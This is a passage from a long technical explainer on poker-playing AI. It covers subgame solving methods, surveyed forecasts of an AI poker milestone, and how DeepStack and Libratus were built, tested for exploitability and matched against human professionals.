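If the sale prices are swapped, so that selling earns $0.50 with tails and loses $0.50 with heads, the second player should now guess heads three quarters of the time. The guessing subgame has the same actions and payoffs as before, but its solution has changed because the first player's alternative, selling, has different payoffs. In poker, the alternatives are the bets, checks and folds that the opponent could have chosen earlier in the hand.

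### Unsafe and safe solving

Claudico's river calculation used what researchers now call *unsafe* subgame solving, which Ganzfried and Sandholm described in a 2015 paper on endgames. The method assumes that both players have followed the blueprint up to the subgame, and finds the best strategy for the ranges this implies.

Suppose the blueprint for the coin game has the second player guess heads half the time, guess tails a quarter of the time, and forfeit the remaining quarter, giving away $1 with each forfeit. A coarse abstraction might produce a poor strategy like this. The first player can earn $0.50 by selling heads and an average of $0.50 by playing on with tails, so the blueprint loses an average of $0.50 a game against the best reply.

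Suppose also that the first player's blueprint plays on three quarters of the time with heads and half the time with tails. Given that the first player has played on, the probability of heads is

0.75 / (0.75 + 0.5) = 60%.

Unsafe solving treats this figure as fixed, so the second player's best strategy is always to guess heads. But the first player can abandon the blueprint and play on only with tails. The second player then loses $0.75, more than under the blueprint.

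The Carnegie Mellon researchers knew about this risk. Ganzfried illustrates it with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the second player chooses without seeing the first player's choice. If the first player always chooses each option with a probability of one third, every reply breaks even on average, so a solver might produce a strategy in which the second player always chooses rock.

Burch, Johanson and Bowling published a safe alternative, *re-solving*, in 2014. For each hand the opponent might hold on entering the subgame, their method records the most the opponent could earn there against the existing strategy. It then modifies the subgame so that the opponent first chooses either to enter it or to collect the recorded value. Against the solution to this modified game, the opponent cannot earn more than before with any hand. Burch and colleagues proved that exploitability in the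 full game therefore does not rise.

In the coin game, the recorded values for the first player are zero with heads and $0.50 with tails. If the second player never forfeits, the first player earns 1 − 2h dollars by playing on with heads and 2h − 1 dollars with tails. These amounts stay at or below the recorded values only if h is between 0.5 and 0.75, which excludes the unsafe answer of 1. By the formula above, the second player now loses between $0.25 and $0.50.

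Re-solving does not guarantee an improvement, however. The original blueprint, including its forfeits, also satisfies the conditions, so the method may return it unchanged. Burch and colleagues meant the method to save memory. A program could discard the strategy for a subgame, keep only the opponent's values at its start, and reconstruct a strategy when play reached it. In the ideal case, splitting a game with S states halfway through leaves parts with about √S states each. For limit hold'em, that would be about 10⁹ states instead of 9 × 10¹⁷.

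The guarantee is also weaker when the calculations are approximate. For a program that re-solves both players' strategies, Burch and colleagues bound the increase in exploitability by

(n − 1)ε₁ + ε₂,

where ε₁ is the exploitability of the original strategy, ε₂ is the error in the new solution, and n is the number of situations the two players can be in at the start of the subgame. On the river, each player can hold any of 1,081 hands, so n is 2,162. An original strategy exploitable by only 1 mbb/game would then allow an increase of more than 2,000 mbb/game. This is a worst case and says little about typical performance, but it shows that a proof of safety did not settle which method would work better at the table.

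In 2016, Matej Moravčík, Martin Schmid and colleagues, who later worked on DeepStack, published *max-margin* solving. Re-solving only requires that the opponent earn no more than the recorded values. Max-margin solving tries to push the opponent's earnings below those values, and makes the smallest reduction across the opponent's possible hands as large as possible. In the coin game, the reductions are 2h − 1 with heads and 1.5 − 2h with tails. The smaller reduction is largest when the two are equal, which happens at h = 0.625. Both are then $0.25.

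The second player then loses $0.375 a game, which is better than the blueprint's $0.50 loss but still well short of the equilibrium result of zero. The method cannot find the equilibrium strategy of guessing heads a quarter of the time, because it considers only the guessing subgame and ignores what the first player would gain or lose by selling. Carnegie Mellon's improved method, which Libratus used, takes alternatives such as selling into account.

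Unsafe solving remained competitive in practice. Ganzfried learned from re-solving's developers that their method performed worse in experiments than his, despite its guarantee. Brown and Sandholm found that unsafe solving sometimes produces strategies with low exploitability, and that max-margin solving does worse than re-solving when the recorded values are estimates of equilibrium values. By 2016, both groups had ways to compute a finer strategy during a hand, but no one had yet shown that the safe methods worked well in a full game of no-limit hold'em.

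### Forecasts made before 2017

Ganzfried's account of the Claudico match lists the problems to solve, chiefly off-tree bets and the effect of a player's own cards on the opponent's range, but gives no date for when a program would win. The following year, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues obtained a dated forecast by surveying researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Between May 3 and June 28, 2016, 352 of them (21%) responded, and the results appeared in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

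One of the survey's 32 milestones was "Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker." The researchers estimated when this would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. Thirty-seven people answered, and their combined forecast reached a probability of 50% after 3.6 years, around the start of 2020. This was among the earliest dates in the survey. The combined forecast for an AI that could write a bestselling novel reached 50% after 33 years.

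The date depends on how one combines the answers and how one words the question. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, reanalysed the 2016 responses with a method less sensitive to outliers and got mid-2021. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that people consistently gave later forecasts when asked for the probability of an event within a certain number of years than when asked for the year in which it would reach a certain probability.

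Whether any program has met the survey's poker milestone as worded depends on interpretation. Zhang and colleagues say Pluribus met it in July 2019, and Scott Alexander reports in *Through a Glass Darkly* that three judges agreed. Levermore (2023), who also scored the survey's milestones, calls his own judgements somewhat subjective.

The argument for a stricter answer is that the World Series of Poker consists of tournaments. In its main event, players keep their winnings and losses from hand to hand, the blinds rise, and anyone who runs out of chips is eliminated. Pluribus played at six-player tables where everyone started each hand with the same number of chips. DeepStack and Libratus faced one opponent at a time. None of the three showed that it could play tournaments as well as the best tournament players. But the question is only whether a program can play well enough to win, and a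 tournament involves enough luck that players well below the best sometimes win.

Later surveys differed on whether to ask the poker question again. Zhang and colleagues left it out of their 2019 survey because they considered the milestone achieved. AI Impacts repeated almost all of the 2016 questions unchanged, including this one, in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). The median answer was 2027, eight years after Pluribus. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) kept every task from 2016 in their 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, whether or not they thought a program had achieved it.

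The 2022 answer is a reason to doubt how much the researchers surveyed in 2016 knew about poker. Alexander suggests that respondents often choose a number of years based on how hard a task sounds, regardless of the current state of research. People who did this in 2016 could have been roughly right about Pluribus by luck. Some respondents in 2022 may also have assumed that a question about the future could not refer to something already done, but Alexander notes that they made similar errors about tasks that ChatGPT achieved three months later. The 2016 forecast also did not directly cover heads-up play, which DeepStack began playing against professionals a little over four months after the survey closed.

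## DeepStack's win over professionals, November and December 2016

Whenever DeepStack has to act, it computes a new strategy, chooses one action from it and discards the rest, rather than following a blueprint computed in advance. The approach builds on safe re-solving, a method Alberta researchers published in 2014. Neural networks make the computation fast enough for live play by estimating what each hand is worth beyond the current round of betting.

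### Continual re-solving

To re-solve, the program needs two lists of numbers: its own range and a counterfactual value for each hand the opponent could hold. A new strategy is safe if the opponent can get no more than the listed value with any hand.

The 2014 method took the opponent's values from an existing strategy for the whole game. DeepStack takes them from its own previous calculation in the same hand, so it never needs a strategy for the whole game. Moravčík and colleagues call this *continual re-solving*. At the start of a hand, DeepStack's range gives every pair of cards the same probability, and the opponent's values come from a calculation that starts at the first decision of the game. Three rules then keep the lists up to date:

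- After its own action, DeepStack updates its range with Bayes' rule, using the strategy it has just computed. It replaces the opponent's values with those that the same calculation gave for the chosen action.
- After new public cards, it removes the hands that contain those cards from its range. It replaces the opponent's values with those that its last calculation gave for these particular cards.
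- After the opponent's action, it changes nothing.

DeepStack does not need to change a hand's stored value when the opponent acts, because that value already assumes the opponent's best action. Suppose the opponent could earn 40 chips with a pair of tens by checking and 30 by betting. The stored value for that hand is 40. If the opponent bets anyway, DeepStack only has to keep the pair of tens from earning more than 40 chips. That limit gives a perfect opponent nothing extra, since checking would also have earned 40.

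This rule also means DeepStack doesn't have to round an off-tree bet to a size it has already considered. It starts each calculation from the actual pot, so it cannot play a strategy for a pot of the wrong size, as Claudico did in its worst folds.

### One hand under these rules

Suppose DeepStack is the dealer, has posted the small blind of 50 chips and holds the ace and five of spades. It computes a strategy for every hand it could hold. The strategy might raise by the size of the pot with probability 0.9 for each pair of aces, 0.3 for each ace-five of the same suit, and zero for a seven and a two. DeepStack draws a random number to choose its action and raises to 300 chips. In its updated range, a particular pair of aces is three times as likely as a particular suited ace-five, and seven-two has probability zero. DeepStack then replaces the opponent's values with those it computed for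 the position after the raise.

The opponent calls, which makes the pot 600 and changes neither list. The flop is the king of spades, the eight of spades and the three of diamonds. DeepStack removes every hand containing one of these cards, which leaves 1,176 of the original 1,326. Its calculation before the flop already produced opponent values for all 22,100 possible flops, so it looks up the values for this one.

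The opponent now bets 250 chips. Again neither list changes, and DeepStack solves the position with 850 chips in the pot and 250 to call. The solver does not need an estimate of which hands the opponent would bet. For each possible hand, it lets the opponent either take the stored value or play on, as in the 2014 method. Over many iterations, the simulated opponent comes to play on only with hands that gain from it, which gives the solver a suitable range for the opponent.

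DeepStack calls, so the pot is 1,100. It updates its range using the probability that it would call with each hand, and stores the opponent's values after a call. The turn card is the two of clubs. DeepStack removes hands containing that card from its range and looks up the opponent's values for the card. If the opponent checks, DeepStack solves again and might bet 550. If the opponent then folds, the hand ends and DeepStack resets its range and the opponent's values to their starting values.

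### Why values at the search limit depend on ranges

Solving to the end of the hand at every decision would take far too long, so DeepStack uses depth-limited search, which stops early and estimates the value of what follows. Chess programs also do this, scoring each position where the search stops with a single number. In their paper on Pluribus, Brown and Sandholm use rock-paper-scissors to show why a single number fails when information is hidden.

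In one version of rock-paper-scissors, the first player chooses a move and keeps it secret until the second player has chosen. A program playing first searches one move ahead and assumes that the second player will follow the equilibrium strategy, choosing each option a third of the time. Rock, paper and scissors then all have a value of zero, so the program could decide to always play rock. But the second player can switch to always playing paper, which lowers the value of rock to −1.

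The values therefore depend on how often the first player chooses each move. In Schmid's first example, the first player chooses rock 20% of the time, paper 20% and scissors 60%, so the second player should always play rock. Rock, paper and scissors are then worth 0, 1 and −1 to the first player. In his second example, the probabilities are 40%, 30% and 30%, so the second player should always play paper, and the same moves are worth −1, 0 and 1.

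A search that uses these values corrects itself. If the strategy is always rock, the values of rock, paper and scissors are −1, 0 and 1, so the strategy earns −1. Regret is 0 for rock, 1 for paper and 2 for scissors, and regret matching switches to playing paper a third of the time and scissors two thirds. The values change in response, and the average strategy approaches one third each. With fixed values of zero, all the regrets would be zero and the strategy would stay at always rock.

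In poker, both players have hidden cards, so the value of a hand depends on both players' ranges. A middling hand on the river is worth more against a range full of bluffs, and how often a player should bluff depends on how often the opponent holds a hand that can call. DeepStack's solver changes both players' strategies on every iteration, which changes the ranges at the search limit, so it has to re-estimate the values there each time.

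These values can also jump after a tiny change in the range. If the first player chooses rock 34% of the time and the other moves 33% each, the best reply is paper, and rock is worth −1. If scissors has the 34% instead, the best reply is rock, so rock is worth 0 and scissors drops from 1 to −1. The first player's average result is −0.01 in both cases. Such jumps make the function harder for a neural network to learn, but Schmid shows that they matter less for approximate solutions. After a small change in the ranges, the old strategy is still nearly optimal and gives nearly the same values, so an estimate can change smoothly and stay close to some good solution.

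### The counterfactual value networks

DeepStack has one network for the flop and one for the turn. Each estimates values at the start of its round, just after the new cards appear. Its inputs are the pot, as a fraction of the players' stacks, and both players' ranges. To make the ranges easier to learn from, DeepStack groups similar hands into 1,000 buckets and inputs the probability of each bucket. The grouping reflects the public cards, because they determine which hands are similar. The betting history isn't an input, since the pot and the ranges contain everything in it that matters for the rest of the hand.

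The network passes its 2,001 inputs through seven fully connected hidden layers of 500 units each. Its 2,000 outputs give each player's value for every bucket, as a fraction of the pot. It has about 3.5 million weights. A final step makes the values consistent with a zero-sum game. For example, if the estimates imply that one player will win 0.30 of the pot on average and the other will lose 0.20, they add up to 0.10 instead of zero. The final step subtracts half of this excess, 0.05, from each player's values, which changes the averages to 0.25 and −0.25.

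The team trained the turn network first, on 10 million random situations. For each one, a generator drew a pot size, four public cards and two ranges. To make a range, it sorted the possible hands by strength, split them into a weaker and a stronger half, and divided the probability between the halves at random. It then divided each half in the same way until every hand had its own probability. Many of these ranges would never occur in sensible play, but the solver goes through strange strategies before it reaches a good one, so the network has to handle the ranges they produce.

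The team solved each situation with 1,000 iterations of CFR+, allowing folds, calls, pot-sized bets and all-in bets, and trained the network to predict the resulting values. Solving the situations took over 175 core-years, or about ten days on the team's 6,144 processor cores.

The flop network learned from 1 million situations. To solve them, the team searched only to the end of the flop round and used the finished turn network to estimate the values beyond it. This took half a GPU-year on a cluster of 20 graphics cards. The method makes flop situations practical to solve, but it can pass errors in the turn network on to the flop network. On situations held out from training, the average error (measured by the Huber loss, which limits the influence of large misses) was 0.026 of the pot for the turn network and 0.034 for the flop network. These figures may overstate the error, because a situation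 can have several equilibria with different values for individual hands, and the network may have predicted values from a different equilibrium than the one the solver found.

The team used no human games to train DeepStack, but chose the distribution of pot sizes to resemble those of older poker programs. Brown and Sandholm object to the amount of computation the approach needs, because it requires solving huge numbers of subgames in advance. They add that this amount rises with the number of players and the amount of hidden information.

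### Fitting the search onto one graphics card

Moravčík and colleagues estimate that limiting the search to four actions reduces the problem at the start of a hand from 10¹⁶⁰ decision points to at most 10¹⁷. That is still too many to solve during play, so DeepStack also considers only a few bet sizes. For its own next action on the flop or turn, it can fold, call, bet half the pot, bet the pot or go all-in. Further into the search, it usually drops the half-pot bet. This leaves about 10⁷ decision points, which DeepStack solves in under five seconds on a single NVIDIA GeForce GTX 1080, a consumer graphics card.

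The team tested small sets of bet sizes on 100 random river situations, comparing the resulting values with those from a long calculation that used nine bet sizes. Pot-sized and all-in bets alone gave an absolute error of 25.5 mbb/game. Adding half-pot and double-pot bets reduced the error only to 21.0 and made the search tree about six times as large. Replacing the pot-sized bet in the original pair with a double-pot bet raised the error to 64.8. In these tests, a small set lost little accuracy if it included the pot-sized bet, which was much more useful than the alternatives.

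The method varies by round. Before the flop, every iteration would have to evaluate 22,100 possible flops, so DeepStack uses a third, auxiliary network that estimates the average over all of them. It uses the full flop network only for the last 20 of its 1,000 iterations, which determine the final strategy. It also saves its results for preflop betting sequences and reuses them in later hands. On the turn, DeepStack solves to the end of the game without a network, but merges similar hands for the river. On the river, it solves the rest of the hand directly.

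DeepStack took 3.0 seconds per action on average and the professionals took 15.4, though some of them were playing several games at once.

### What Theorem 1 guarantees

Moravčík and colleagues prove that continual re-solving approaches an equilibrium as its parts improve. If the value function's error is less than ε and each calculation runs for T iterations of CFR, the strategy's exploitability is less than

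k₁ε + k₂/√T,

where k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. More iterations shrink the second term at the same rate as in plain CFR. The first term shrinks only if the value function becomes more accurate.

A more detailed version shows how errors build up during a hand. After d re-solving steps, exploitability is at most

(d + 1)k/√T + (2d + 1)jε,

where k and j are again constants. For four steps, this is 5k/√T + 9jε. Each decision adds a fixed amount of error, so one inaccurate calculation does not multiply the errors that follow. Here ε limits the sum of the errors over all the opponent's hands. A low average error on test situations does not establish such a limit for every situation the search might reach.

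The researchers acknowledge that their short menu of bets "voids the soundness property of Theorem 1". For the pair of tens, for example, DeepStack stores a value of 40 chips because that is the most the opponent can earn with the actions in the search. If a bet outside the menu would earn 45, the stored value is too low. DeepStack will try to hold the opponent to 40 after that bet, which may be impossible, and the attempt can distort its strategy against other hands. Solving from the actual pot avoids rounding errors, but it cannot correct a stored value that was calculated without the bet.

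DeepStack also departs from the theorem in other ways. The proof uses the values a perfect opponent would earn against DeepStack's strategy, but the program stores the values the opponent's strategy earns in DeepStack's own calculation. The team found that this generally produced less exploitable strategies in smaller games, but has not proved the method sound. When DeepStack acts first in a betting round, it also speeds up the calculation by relying heavily on an estimate of the opponent's range, so the theorem's guarantee no longer holds if the estimate is wrong.

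The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect the method to work, but it does not establish a limit on how exploitable the program that played the professionals was. The evidence for that program's strength comes from its matches and from tests that looked for weaknesses.

### The matches against 33 professionals

The International Federation of Poker recruited 33 players from 17 countries through its member organizations. According to Amii, the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute, the federation also supported the research. Players qualified by describing themselves as professionals when they registered, and they did not have to specialize in heads-up play.

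The matches took place online between November 7 and December 12, 2016. The organizers asked each player to complete 3,000 hands within four weeks and allowed up to four games at a time. The top three players received 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars. The organizers ranked players by their AIVAT scores, which reduce the effect of lucky cards.

The players completed 44,852 hands, and DeepStack won 486 ± 40 mbb/game after the adjustment. Michael Bowling, who led the Alberta group, called this "an astonishingly high win rate" in an interview for Science Connected Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence System Wins at Poker* (2017). He said the professionals would have lost only a bit more by folding every hand, which loses 750 mbb/game.

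The total combines two different groups. Eleven players completed their 3,000 hands, one of them after the deadline, and DeepStack beat them by an average of 394 mbb/game. The other 22 played 11,852 hands, and their individual results imply an average loss of about 740 mbb/game, almost as much as they would have lost by folding every hand. Players who were losing badly had little chance of a prize and so little reason to continue, which may explain part of the difference. The 394 mbb/game figure is the better guide to how DeepStack did against people who took the match seriously, though the players who finished may have been the ones who were doing well.

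DeepStack beat ten of the eleven finishers by statistically significant margins. The exception was Martin Sturc, who lost by an estimated 70 ± 119 mbb/game, a range from a 49 mbb/game win for him to a 189 mbb/game loss. His result was the best of the eleven, so luck probably helped him somewhat, even after the adjustment.

These individual results depend heavily on the AIVAT adjustment, which reduced the standard deviation by 85%. Before the adjustment, three of the eleven finishers were ahead of DeepStack, including Sturc by 515 ± 575 mbb/game, and only four had lost by a significant margin.

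### The local best response test

The team also tested DeepStack for weaknesses with local best response (LBR), which had exposed flaws in the competition programs. Two members of the team, Lisý and Bowling, introduced LBR in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016).

LBR needs access to the probabilities with which the tested program would act with each hand. It starts by treating all the program's possible hands as equally likely and updates this range with Bayes' rule after every action. When LBR has to act, it compares folding, calling and a fixed set of bets, on the assumption that nobody will bet again afterwards. If there is no bet to call, the value of betting a chips into a pot of P is

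fP + (1 − f)(w(P + a) − (1 − w)a),

where f is the probability that the program folds and w is LBR's chance of winning against the hands that don't fold.

Suppose the pot is 100 and LBR wins 40% of the time against the program's whole range, so checking is worth 40 chips. If LBR bets 100, the program might fold 70% of the time and beat LBR in 80% of the remaining cases. The bet is then worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (0.2 × 200 − 0.8 × 100) = 58 chips, so LBR bets. If the program folded only half the time and the remaining hands were equally strong, the bet would be worth 30 chips and LBR would check.

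LBR then plays many hands in this way. Because it follows the rules of the game, its average winnings cannot exceed what a perfect opponent would win. They therefore give a lower bound on exploitability, which depends on which bets LBR considers and when. The table shows LBR's winnings in mbb/game for the settings the DeepStack team used. Negative numbers mean that LBR lost.

| Program | Folds and calls only | Pot-sized and all-in bets on turn and river | 56 bet sizes on turn and river | 56 bet sizes on flop only |
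|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean (2014) | 721 | 3,852 | 4,675 | 983 |
| Slumbot (2016) | 522 | 4,020 | 3,763 | 1,227 |
| Act1 (2016) | 407 | 2,597 | 3,302 | 847 |
| DeepStack | −428 ± 87 | −383 ± 219 | −775 ± 255 | −602 ± 214 |

Each of the three competition programs loses more than 3,000 mbb/game in at least one setting, and all three lose even when LBR never bets. Lisý and Bowling attribute more of the losses to merged hands than to missing bet sizes. Against the 2014 Hyperborean, LBR won as much with the bets in that program's own abstraction as with all 56 sizes. The test did not include the 2016 winner, Baby Tartanian8, because its authors could not support the evaluation before the paper's deadline.

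LBR did not beat DeepStack in any setting. The flop test matters most because DeepStack relies most on its networks there. The team also tested DeepStack with both fewer and more betting options, and LBR lost by about 400 to 480 mbb/game in each case. DeepStack lacks the large, easily found weaknesses of the earlier programs.

But a loss for LBR does not put an upper limit on its opponent's exploitability. The strategy that merged no hands beat LBR when both used the same few bets, yet Lisý and Bowling report that a perfect opponent limited to those bets would have won 90 mbb/game from it. LBR itself exploited that strategy heavily when it could use 56 bet sizes. DeepStack beat LBR even with 56 sizes available, but this example shows that LBR can lose heavily to a strategy with serious flaws.

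LBR also performs poorly against some very weak players. A player who always calls can lose about 50 big blinds a hand to a perfect opponent, who would wait for all the public cards and then go all-in with any hand more likely to win than lose. LBR goes all-in as soon as its chance of winning exceeds 50%, even if more cards are to come. Against this player, it won only 34 big blinds a hand when it could bet on every round, but 49 when Lisý and Bowling made it wait until the turn to bet.

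*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) compared LBR with a program that learns to exploit a fixed opponent through search and reinforcement learning. The comparison used a version of no-limit hold'em with only pot-sized and all-in bets. Against a player who chose actions at random, LBR found 65% of the exploitability and the learned program found 99%. Against a player who always called, LBR found 99% and the learned program found 69%. Neither method reliably finds the best reply, even against these simple opponents.

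LBR's main limit is that it looks only one action ahead. It cannot plan to check a strong hand and raise later, or to make a small bet now to set up a large bluff on the river. Moravčík and colleagues therefore conclude that either DeepStack is much less exploitable than earlier programs or finding its weaknesses requires a more sophisticated search.

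## Libratus's win over specialists, January 2017

Libratus was Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's second attempt to beat heads-up specialists, 20 months after Claudico lost. Unlike DeepStack, it starts from a blueprint strategy for the whole game. It mostly follows the blueprint through the flop, then computes a finer strategy during play from the turn onward. Each night of the match, it extended the blueprint to cover bet sizes its opponents had been using.

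### The blueprint

The blueprint is most detailed in the rounds where Libratus follows it. It merges no hands before the flop or on the flop. On the turn, it sorts 55 million possible hands into 2.5 million buckets, or about 22 hands per bucket. On the river, it sorts 2.4 billion hands into 1.25 million buckets, or about 1,900 per bucket. Libratus can use such coarse groups because it never plays the blueprint's strategy in the last two rounds and uses it there only to estimate how much each hand should earn.

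For most of the betting, the designers chose bet sizes, expressed as fractions or multiples of the pot, that earlier competition programs had often used. For the first few actions of a hand, an optimization algorithm adjusted the sizes until it reached a locally optimal set. The abstraction also gave the opponent more bet sizes than it gave Libratus, to reduce the errors from rounding the opponent's bets. In *Libratus*, Brown and Sandholm put the size of the resulting game at 10¹² decision points, compared with 10¹⁶¹ in the full game.

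The team solved this smaller game using Monte Carlo CFR, with a shortcut that skips most visits to poor actions. For about the first half of the iterations, the algorithm explored every action of the player it was updating. After that, it tried an action whose regret R had fallen below a negative threshold C with probability

K / (K + C − R),

where K is a positive constant. With K = 100 and C = −200, for example, an action with a regret of −500 has a 100/400 = 25% chance of a visit, and one with a regret of −5,000 has a chance of about 2%. The probability never falls below a fixed minimum, so an action that looked bad early on can still recover.

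Skipping poor actions made the computation faster and improved the strategy. All the hands in a bucket share one strategy, and each update for one hand shifts that strategy toward what suits that hand best. Some of these hands arise only after an action that no sensible player would take. Once the algorithm mostly stops visiting them, the hands that occur in real play determine the bucket's strategy.

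### Solving a subgame with two possible hands

Libratus solves a new subgame when play reaches the turn, or earlier if no more bets are possible. It uses CFR+ and merges no hands in the subgame. As in earlier safe methods, the solver limits what the opponent can earn with each possible hand. Libratus takes these limits from the blueprint's estimates of each hand's value.

Take the river example again, with 100 chips in the pot. Libratus has a middling hand and faces a bet of 100 from an opponent who holds either a certain winner or a certain loser. If Libratus calls with probability c, the opponent earns on average

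- 100 + 100c chips with the winner, and
- 100(1 − c) − 100c = 100 − 200c chips with the loser.

In equilibrium, Libratus calls half the time, so the winner earns 150 and the loser earns nothing.

Suppose the blueprint overestimates both values, at 160 for the winner and 10 for the loser. Libratus builds an *augmented subgame*, in which a simulated opponent receives one of the two hands and then has a choice. The opponent can take the estimate for that hand as an *alternative payoff*, which ends the game, or play on. The *margin* for a hand is its alternative payoff minus what it earns by playing on:

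- for the winner, 160 − (100 + 100c) = 60 − 100c;
- for the loser, 10 − (100 − 200c) = 200c − 90.

Both margins are at least zero if c is between 0.45 and 0.6. The method that Brown and Sandholm analyse, *Estimated-Maxmargin*, makes the smaller margin as large as possible. This happens when the two are equal, at c = 0.5, where both margins are 10. Libratus therefore calls exactly as often as it should, even though both estimates were wrong.

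Errors in opposite directions do more harm. If the blueprint values the loser at −10 instead of 10, the loser's margin becomes 200c − 110, and the two margins are equal at c ≈ 0.57. Libratus then calls too often, and the winner earns about 157 chips, 7 more than in equilibrium.

### What Theorem 1 guarantees for Libratus

Brown and Sandholm prove a limit on how much such errors can raise exploitability. They compare the new strategy with the least exploitable strategy that Libratus could reach by changing its play only in the subgames. If every estimate of what a hand would earn against that least exploitable strategy is within Δ of the true value, the new strategy's exploitability is at most 2Δ higher.

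The ideal strategy would leave every margin at −Δ or better, because each estimate is at most Δ too low. A strategy chosen to maximize the smallest margin does at least as well, so no hand can earn more than Δ above its estimate. The estimate may be Δ too high, so no hand can earn more than 2Δ above its true value. In the last example, Δ is 10, so the theorem limits the increase to 20 chips. The actual increase was 7.

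The earlier safe methods took their limits from the blueprint, the existing strategy. When the blueprint is poor, these limits are too generous, and the solver can meet them without improving the strategy much. Libratus uses limits closer to the equilibrium values, but it is no longer guaranteed to do at least as well as the blueprint.

This works only if a poor strategy can still give good estimates. Brown and Sandholm tested this in a simplified hold'em that ends after the flop round, where the second player wins 37 mbb/game under perfect play. They solved an abstraction with only 0.02% of the game's size. A perfect opponent would win 21 mbb/game against the second player's strategy from this abstraction. But the abstraction's estimate of the second player's equilibrium winnings was 35 mbb/game, close to the true value of 37.

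The theorem does not fully cover the program that played the match. It assumes that the solver maximizes the smallest margin, which holds if the subgame contains no abstraction. Libratus merged no hands in its subgames but considered only a limited set of bets. When it first reached the turn, it also used unsafe solving, which relies on the opponent having followed the blueprint. Brown and Sandholm chose this because unsafe solving often performs well and needs less stored information. Libratus used safe solving for all later calculations in the hand. Nobody can measure Δ in the full game, so the theorem gives no figure for Libratus's exploitability.

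### Hands that only a mistake could bring

A seven and a two of different suits is widely considered the worst starting hand, and a good player folds it immediately. Earlier safe methods prevented the opponent from gaining anything with this hand in a later subgame, which could weaken the program's defense against hands the opponent was likely to hold. Libratus allowed the opponent to gain with such a hand, as long as folding it would still have been better.

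In the river example, suppose the opponent should have folded the losing hand earlier. Folding would have saved 40 chips, but reaching the river with the hand is worth only 10 according to the blueprint. The mistake cost the opponent 30 chips, which Brown and Sandholm call a *gift*. Libratus adds the gift to the hand's alternative payoff, raising it from 10 to 40. With the original estimate of 160 for the winner, the margins are now 60 − 100c and 200c − 60, which are equal at c = 0.4.

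Libratus therefore calls less often. The losing hand earns 20 chips by bluffing, less than the 40 it would have saved by folding. The winning hand earns 140 chips instead of 150, so Libratus does better against an opponent who avoids the mistake.

Libratus must not let an opponent's hand gain back more, on average across the possible river cards, than an earlier mistake lost. If the mistake lost 30 chips and two river cards were equally likely, the program could let the hand gain 30 after each card, or 60 after one and nothing after the other. Allowing 60 after both would make the mistake profitable. In the researchers' tests, larger allowances that broke this rule usually reduced exploitability further, but they gave up part of the guarantee and in at least one case made the strategy worse.

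### A new solution after every bet

Libratus also uses alternative payoffs when an opponent makes an off-tree bet. It builds a subgame that starts from the actual bet. The alternative payoff for each hand is the most the opponent could have earned with that hand by choosing an action in the abstraction. The opponent should then gain nothing by betting off-tree.

Suppose the opponent bets 150 chips into the pot of 100, and the abstraction contains only checks and bets of 100 and 200. The best of these actions earns 167 chips with the winner (by betting 200) and zero with the loser. If Libratus calls the bet of 150 with probability c, the margins are about

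- 167 − (100 + 150c) = 67 − 150c for the winner, and
- 0 − (100 − 250c) = 250c − 100 for the loser.

They are equal at c ≈ 0.417, close to the correct answer of 0.4. Libratus gives up only 2.5 chips to the winner and nothing to the loser, whereas it would lose 15 or 17 chips by rounding the bet.

From the turn onward, Libratus solved a new subgame after every bet by the opponent. Brown and Sandholm call this *nested* subgame solving because each solution became the starting point for the next. As in DeepStack, each calculation used the actual pot size.

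Libratus also changed its bet sizes from one hand to the next. When it first solved a subgame in a hand, it drew a percentage between 0 and 8 at random and made all its bets that much larger or smaller for the rest of the hand. A bet of 1,000 chips might become 940 in one hand and 1,070 in another, so its opponents could not prepare responses to a fixed set of sizes.

### The overnight self-improver

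In the first two betting rounds, when an opponent bet an amount that wasn't in the blueprint, Libratus usually rounded it to one that was. Solving a new subgame that early would have required treating many different hands as identical, which the blueprint didn't do in those rounds. The blueprint included many bet sizes, which kept the rounding errors small, but a human who found a size it covered badly could exploit it repeatedly.

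The third module, the *self-improver*, reduced these errors during the match. Each day, it checked which bet sizes the four players together had used most in the first betting round and how far each was from the nearest size in the blueprint. If the blueprint contained raises to 250 and 300 chips, for example, a raise to 275 would take priority over an equally popular raise to 295. The program selected three sizes, the number it could typically solve to reasonable accuracy in 24 hours, and computed responses to them overnight.

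By each morning, Libratus had added the bet sizes for which the calculation had converged well enough. It could add at most three a night, or 57 over the 19 nights between the first and last days.

Some of these calculations included a default bet size alongside the new one, so they did not assume the opponent always used the new size. Others left out the default size and did make that assumption. This was riskier, so Libratus used those results only against an opponent who chose the new size most of the time.

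With this exception, the self-improver did not adapt to individual opponents. The humans' bets determined which gaps it filled, and it then computed an approximate equilibrium response that would work against anyone.

### Tests in smaller games

Brown and Sandholm tested subgame solving in cut-down versions of hold'em with two or three betting rounds and only two bet sizes, where they could compute exploitability exactly. The table gives the results in mbb/game.

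| Method | Small two-round game | Large two-round game | Three-round game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | 91.3 | 41.3 | 346 |
| Unsafe solving | 5.51 | 397 | 79.3 |
| Safe solving | 22.6 | 9.84 | 72.6 |

Safe solving reduced exploitability by more than a factor of four in all three games. Unsafe solving reduced it even further in the smallest game, but in the large two-round game it made the strategy nearly ten times as exploitable as the most detailed of the three blueprints tested. With the coarsest blueprint in that game, unsafe solving reduced exploitability from 284 to 66 mbb/game, so its success in one test does not reliably predict success in another.

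The largest improvement over earlier safe methods came from using estimated values as the alternative payoffs. In the three-round game, this lowered exploitability from 346 to 76 mbb/game, while the 2014 re-solving method lowered it only to 252. Adding the allowance for mistakes and a method for handling uncertain estimates lowered it only slightly more, to 73.

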